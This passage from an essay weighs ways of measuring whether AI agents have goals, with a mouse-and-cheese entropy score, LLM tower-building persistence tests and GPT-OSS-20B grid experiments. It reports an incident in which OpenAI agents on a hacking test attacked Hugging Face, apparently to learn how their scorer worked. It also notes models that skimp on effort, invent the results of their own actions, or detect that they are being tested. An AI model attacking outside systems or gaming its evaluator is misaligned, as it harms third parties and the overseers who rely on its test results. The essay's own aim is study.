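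### The value of a goal to someone predicting a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids the trouble with the random path by comparing a supposed goal with pure chance. In its main example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse can tell where the cheese is. Somebody who knows nothing about the mouse gives each side a probability of one half. Somebody who supposes that it wants the cheese will predict its choice better if it usually goes to the cheese.

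This second predictor need not assume that the mouse never fails. He gives each choice a probability proportional to

e^(β × value of the choice),

where β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. If β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the better arm. Suppose that getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. When β is ln 2, the two choices have weights of 2 and ½, so the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Of all the rules that would get it the cheese this often, this one assumes the least about anything else the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* for this reason. They choose the β that fits the behaviour best, then calculate how much better the predictions are than chance.

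For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, each correct prediction gains log2(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, over a guess of one half. Each wrong one loses 1.32 bits. The average is

0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits per choice.

Attributing the goal to the mouse improves predictions by 1 bit per choice if it always goes to the cheese, and by nothing if it goes there half the time. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 for a mouse that always succeeds and 0.19 for one that succeeds 80% of the time; the conversion to bits is not theirs.

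The score measures evidence. Ten successful choices in a row add 10 bits to it, which means that the goal predicted them 1,024 times as well as chance did. Dennett's coin-tossing tournament needed the same number of people to guarantee that somebody would win ten tosses in a row by luck.

The highest possible score per choice is the logarithm of the number of options. A lectern has only one option, staying where it is, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so predicting that it will remain at the centre of the civilised world scores zero. Any goal that a system can't affect also scores zero, however well things turn out for the system.

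Behaviour also provides less evidence of a goal when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. The agent always followed the best possible policy, but as they widened the target from one square to four, its score for the stated goal fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. When they instead had a computer search for the goal that best explained the same behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

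### What the score leaves out

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Adding a minus sign to the score fixes this. A goal that nobody thought to test is much harder to deal with. If the mouse cares only about which arm is darker, and the experimenters vary the light independently of the cheese, it will go to the cheese half the time and score zero, even if it chooses the darker arm every time. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal and does not prove that there is none.

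Counting the actions themselves as the goal can also make the score meaninglessly high. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for wanting to do what it does. The goal has to concern something beyond the action, such as reaching the cheese rather than turning left. MacDermott and colleagues therefore thought that measuring a language model's goals by the text it produces would not be very informative.

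Even then, two goals can predict the same behaviour until conditions change. Suppose the experimenters always put the cheese in the left arm. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that has learned to turn left will both score 1 bit. If the experimenters then start moving the cheese around, the first mouse will keep its score and the second mouse's score will fall to zero. MacDermott and colleagues left such changes to later work. Their method also requires researchers to run many different policies in the system's world, and they tried it only on small simulations.

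### Models that measure a block only once

Language models gave researchers a new difficulty. An agent that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

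A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, a model might have to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, where random choices would produce towers averaging 15 centimetres. If the model's skill at measuring would let it reach 17 but it reaches only 16.5, it scores 1.5/2, or 0.75.

The blocks in the experiment were between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would take the average of several measurements. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to find the height of one block, then used its errors to simulate how well it should do at measuring the blocks and then building something. Other tasks had the model divide the blocks into two towers of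 similar height, sometimes while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and showed it irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most of the models did not use their full abilities. Every one of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, wrote "for now, I'll proceed", and then built poor towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

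The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model as well as the task. The order was also similar when the researchers made a tower fall to see whether the model would rebuild it. But a low score does not prove that a model has no goals, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. A low-scoring model's training may have rewarded short answers and quick work, so it may have been pursuing speed at the expense of accuracy.

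One of the extra tests counts how many times a model measures a single block. A high count seems to be a good sign of persistence, but weaker models sometimes got stuck and repeated the same command, so the count can't distinguish a careful model from one caught in a loop. All eight models were in use by early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the results of their own actions.

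### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and that reasons before acting. They asked it to reach a goal square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The model could see the whole grid and chose one step at a time. They made ten grids for each combination of size and number of walls, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

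About 87% of its moves were the best available, averaged over the different sizes. The figure was 100% on open grids and about two-thirds in full mazes. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start with the goal. A model that had only learned to go up and to the right would have failed on many of these altered grids.

They then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Under 3% of its moves in this version were bad, but three-quarters of those took it towards the key. Another version had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up this key 67% of the time. An agent indifferent to keys should do so about half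 the time, unless it already preferred that route.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. This sounds like a habit, but one could also say that the model wanted the key, and the behaviour they recorded fits both descriptions.

They also looked inside the model, much as Jenner and colleagues had done with the chess network. They trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal values just before it began to reason. The reconstructed map had around 70% of the squares right and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their real positions, but it often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map.

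If the map shows what the model believed, most of its mistakes were sensible steps based on false beliefs. The intentional stance explains a mouse running into a cat it had failed to see in the same way. But an unrelated map would also justify some wrong moves by luck, since on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Overall, the model's move matched the best move on the map 82.5% of the time and the best move on the real grid about 87% of the time. We would expect a record of the model's beliefs to predict its moves better than the real grid does.

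When the maps allowed several possible positions for the model and its goal, they accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues attribute the better fit to this blurring. Allowing several positions is a reasonable way to represent uncertainty, but it also makes it easier to find one that fits any given move.

Changing the model's internal values would be a better test because it could show whether the model uses the map. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced these values with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the values in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing them in one layer, at the points where they had read off the map, had no effect. So it is still unclear whether the map they found guides the model's steps.

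### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The question of whether AI agents have goals came up in a real incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With OpenAI's permission, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

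This explanation attributes a false belief to the agents as well as a desire. They thought the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way, so they expected a right answer alone to fail. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents' interest in the scorer would have been hard to understand for someone who knew only how it really worked. It makes sense once we know what they believed, just as it makes sense for a programmer to correct Gemini when she sees which tool it thinks she is using.

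The case for explaining the attack by a goal is much like Dennett's case for saying that a stockbroker wants to buy shares. A single aim describes what the agents' many different actions had in common, in far fewer words than a list of those actions. Unlike a summary that merely fits the record, it also implies that most of the agents would have lost interest in how the scorer worked if they had known that it looked only at the answer.

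METR's report acknowledges that its evidence has limits. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they said these were often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. They also inferred the motive mostly from what the agents they were studying had written. Those writings are better evidence than a chatbot's remarks about itself, because the agents acted on much of what they wrote, but nobody had varied the agents' beliefs to see whether their actions would change.

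Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, criticizes this way of talking about AI for a different reason. He thinks people in the industry explain what their models do by the models' intentions and ignore the builders' decisions. One of his examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who said that the models attacked Hugging Face as part of a general strategy to understand how the test would grade them. Salvaggio complains that Coxon treats the model as an independent actor and does not ask how commercial pressure shaped it. He thinks this talk helps companies because it shifts accountability from the designers to the machine and leads governments to regulate the product rather than the company.

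He wants to keep the intentional stance. He often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but he wants designers to then ask where the "trying" came from. He also criticises people who take only the design stance and treat a model as completely predictable or its words as meaningless. A program that produces text can open applications and run code, so its output can do harm whether or not anyone intended it.

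Salvaggio is right that a goal is only the beginning of an explanation. Saying that the agents wanted to understand the scorer assumes intelligence that still has to be explained, and part of that explanation would be how their training made a passing score matter so much to them. People's decisions also affected the outcome. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received unintentionally impossible tasks. OpenAI described one of the models involved, an internal one, as highly persistent.

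These facts are compatible with METR's explanation. An impossible task gives an agent that wants to pass a reason to look for another way, so both the designers' mistake and the agents' aim help explain what the agents did. The charge that people ignore the design stance doesn't apply well to METR's report, which gives both kinds of explanation. It applies better to people who mention only the agents' aims. Even then, those aims do not excuse the company, just as a guard dog's desires do not excuse the man who trained it to bite strangers.

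### Telling a goal from a habit

Psychologists have a standard test of whether an animal acts to get a result or from habit. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and see whether it still presses. A rat that was pressing to get food should press less, so one that keeps pressing at the old rate has a habit. Everitt and colleagues mention these *devaluation* tests among the methods psychologists use for people and animals, and define a habit as behaviour that is relatively insensitive to the value of its result.

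The same method could settle why GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key. Researchers could tell the model that picking up a key would end the game in failure. If it then avoided keys, it had probably picked them up because it expected them to help. If it kept picking them up at the old rate while writing that it must not, "habit" would be a better description. A third group of runs could replace the key with an object that plays no part in games, to check that the model was not simply drawn to anything unusual on the grid.

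Everitt and colleagues came close to a devaluation test when they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The model did worse after this prompt and better when told to "really go for it", though still far from as well as it could. This suggests that its effort depended partly on the value of the result. But the prompt may instead have led the model to play a bored assistant, whose low effort need not depend on that value. A better test would change the facts of the task without telling the model how to feel about them.

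Researchers could put the agents from the July attack in a sealed copy of the test, with a simulated outside world so that no real company is at risk. They could tell some agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the answer, and others that it also checks how they reached it. They could also put information about the scorer in one place and a list of answers in another. If METR is right about the motive, the agents told that the scorer also checks their method should look for the information about it much more often than the others do. If the agents just have a habit of exploring any system they can reach, the two groups should behave alike.

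Another possibility is that many agents joined the attack because others had already started it. The researchers could test this by running some agents alone and others in groups. They would also have to make sure the agents believed the simulation was real. In the honesty tests about the agent under the White House, larger and newer models often realised they were being tested, and an agent that suspects a test may behave unusually well or badly.

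No single experiment of this kind would separate goals from habits in general. An agent might respond sensibly when the scorer changes and still pick up every key it sees. Similarly, a man with a new job may plan his route carefully on Monday and turn towards his old office on Tuesday. On Dennett's view, we should attribute the goal of getting to the new job where it predicts what he does, and explain the wrong turn by how he acquired the habit.

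### Whether a goal we can't do without is real

Suppose an agent passes all these tests, and nobody can predict what it does without saying what it wants. For Dennett, nothing more could be needed for it to have a goal. The philosopher Christian List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he proposes that the success of the intentional stance is *evidence* that a system is an agent, not the definition of one. He compares it with a driving licence, which is a good sign that somebody can drive but isn't the ability itself. Physicists likewise take the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists.

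List sets three conditions for free will. The system must act on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. He illustrates the last condition with a voter who raises his arm to vote yes. The voter's intention causes the movement if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his nerve cells doesn't make the difference in this way, because with a slightly different pattern of nerve signals he could still have had the same intention and would still have raised his arm.

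A devaluation test makes the same kinds of comparison. One group of agents has the belief about the scorer and another lacks it, and the researchers check whether behaviour varies with the belief. On List's account, a positive result would show that the belief made a difference to what the agents did, not only that it is convenient to speak of beliefs. Dennett could accept the experiment, since he had argued in the same way about the restaurant with the "Free Lunch" sign.

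List argues that more than one action is possible for a computer program when we describe it by its beliefs and goals, even if the machine follows fixed rules. The same description can fit many different states of the machine, and these may lead to different actions. A critic may object that the program's present state and input fix what it does next, but List answers that they do so only at the level of single operations in the machine. He applies the same argument to people, whose brains may also follow fixed laws.

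List and Dennett disagree about simple systems. Dennett was willing to credit a chess computer with beliefs and desires, and a thermostat with very rudimentary versions of them. List thinks we should not treat either as a real chooser, because we can explain them equally well without mentioning choices. For example, we can describe a chess computer as a system that turns each position into another by a fixed rule. But he admits in a note that if we can state the rule only by saying which result the program is trying to maximise, we may not have removed choice from the explanation.

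List's standard also brings back the problem of the clever engineer. He says an AI system may be a real agent, as people are, if it is so complicated that nobody can in practice explain it without attributing intentions to it. But how complicated a system seems depends on who is studying it. Nobody can predict GPT-OSS-20B's next step from its roughly 20 billion parameters, but someone who assumes it wants to reach the goal square is right about 87% of the time. That assumption may be needed because the model really has that goal, or because nobody has yet found a simple rule that predicts its steps as well.

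List can reply that evidence is sometimes misleading, which is a good reason not to define agency by it. If somebody found the simple rule, he could say that we had been wrong about the model, whereas someone who defined agency by the explanations we can't do without would have to say that the model had stopped being an agent. Dennett would avoid that result differently, because he held that the pattern was there whether or not anyone needed it. For both of them, searching for simpler rules is the fairest test of the claim that an agent has a goal. Orseau and colleagues made such a search on their small grid, where a computer could consider all the device rules of one kind together, but for a large language model, researchers can try only the rules they think of.

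List thinks a system can have free will in his sense without being responsible for what it does. Responsibility, in his view, also requires the ability to think about right and wrong, which he says most animals lack, although some of them make choices. He also thinks a system can make choices without being conscious. An agent could therefore have real goals that explain why it attacked a company, while the people who built and tested it remain to blame.
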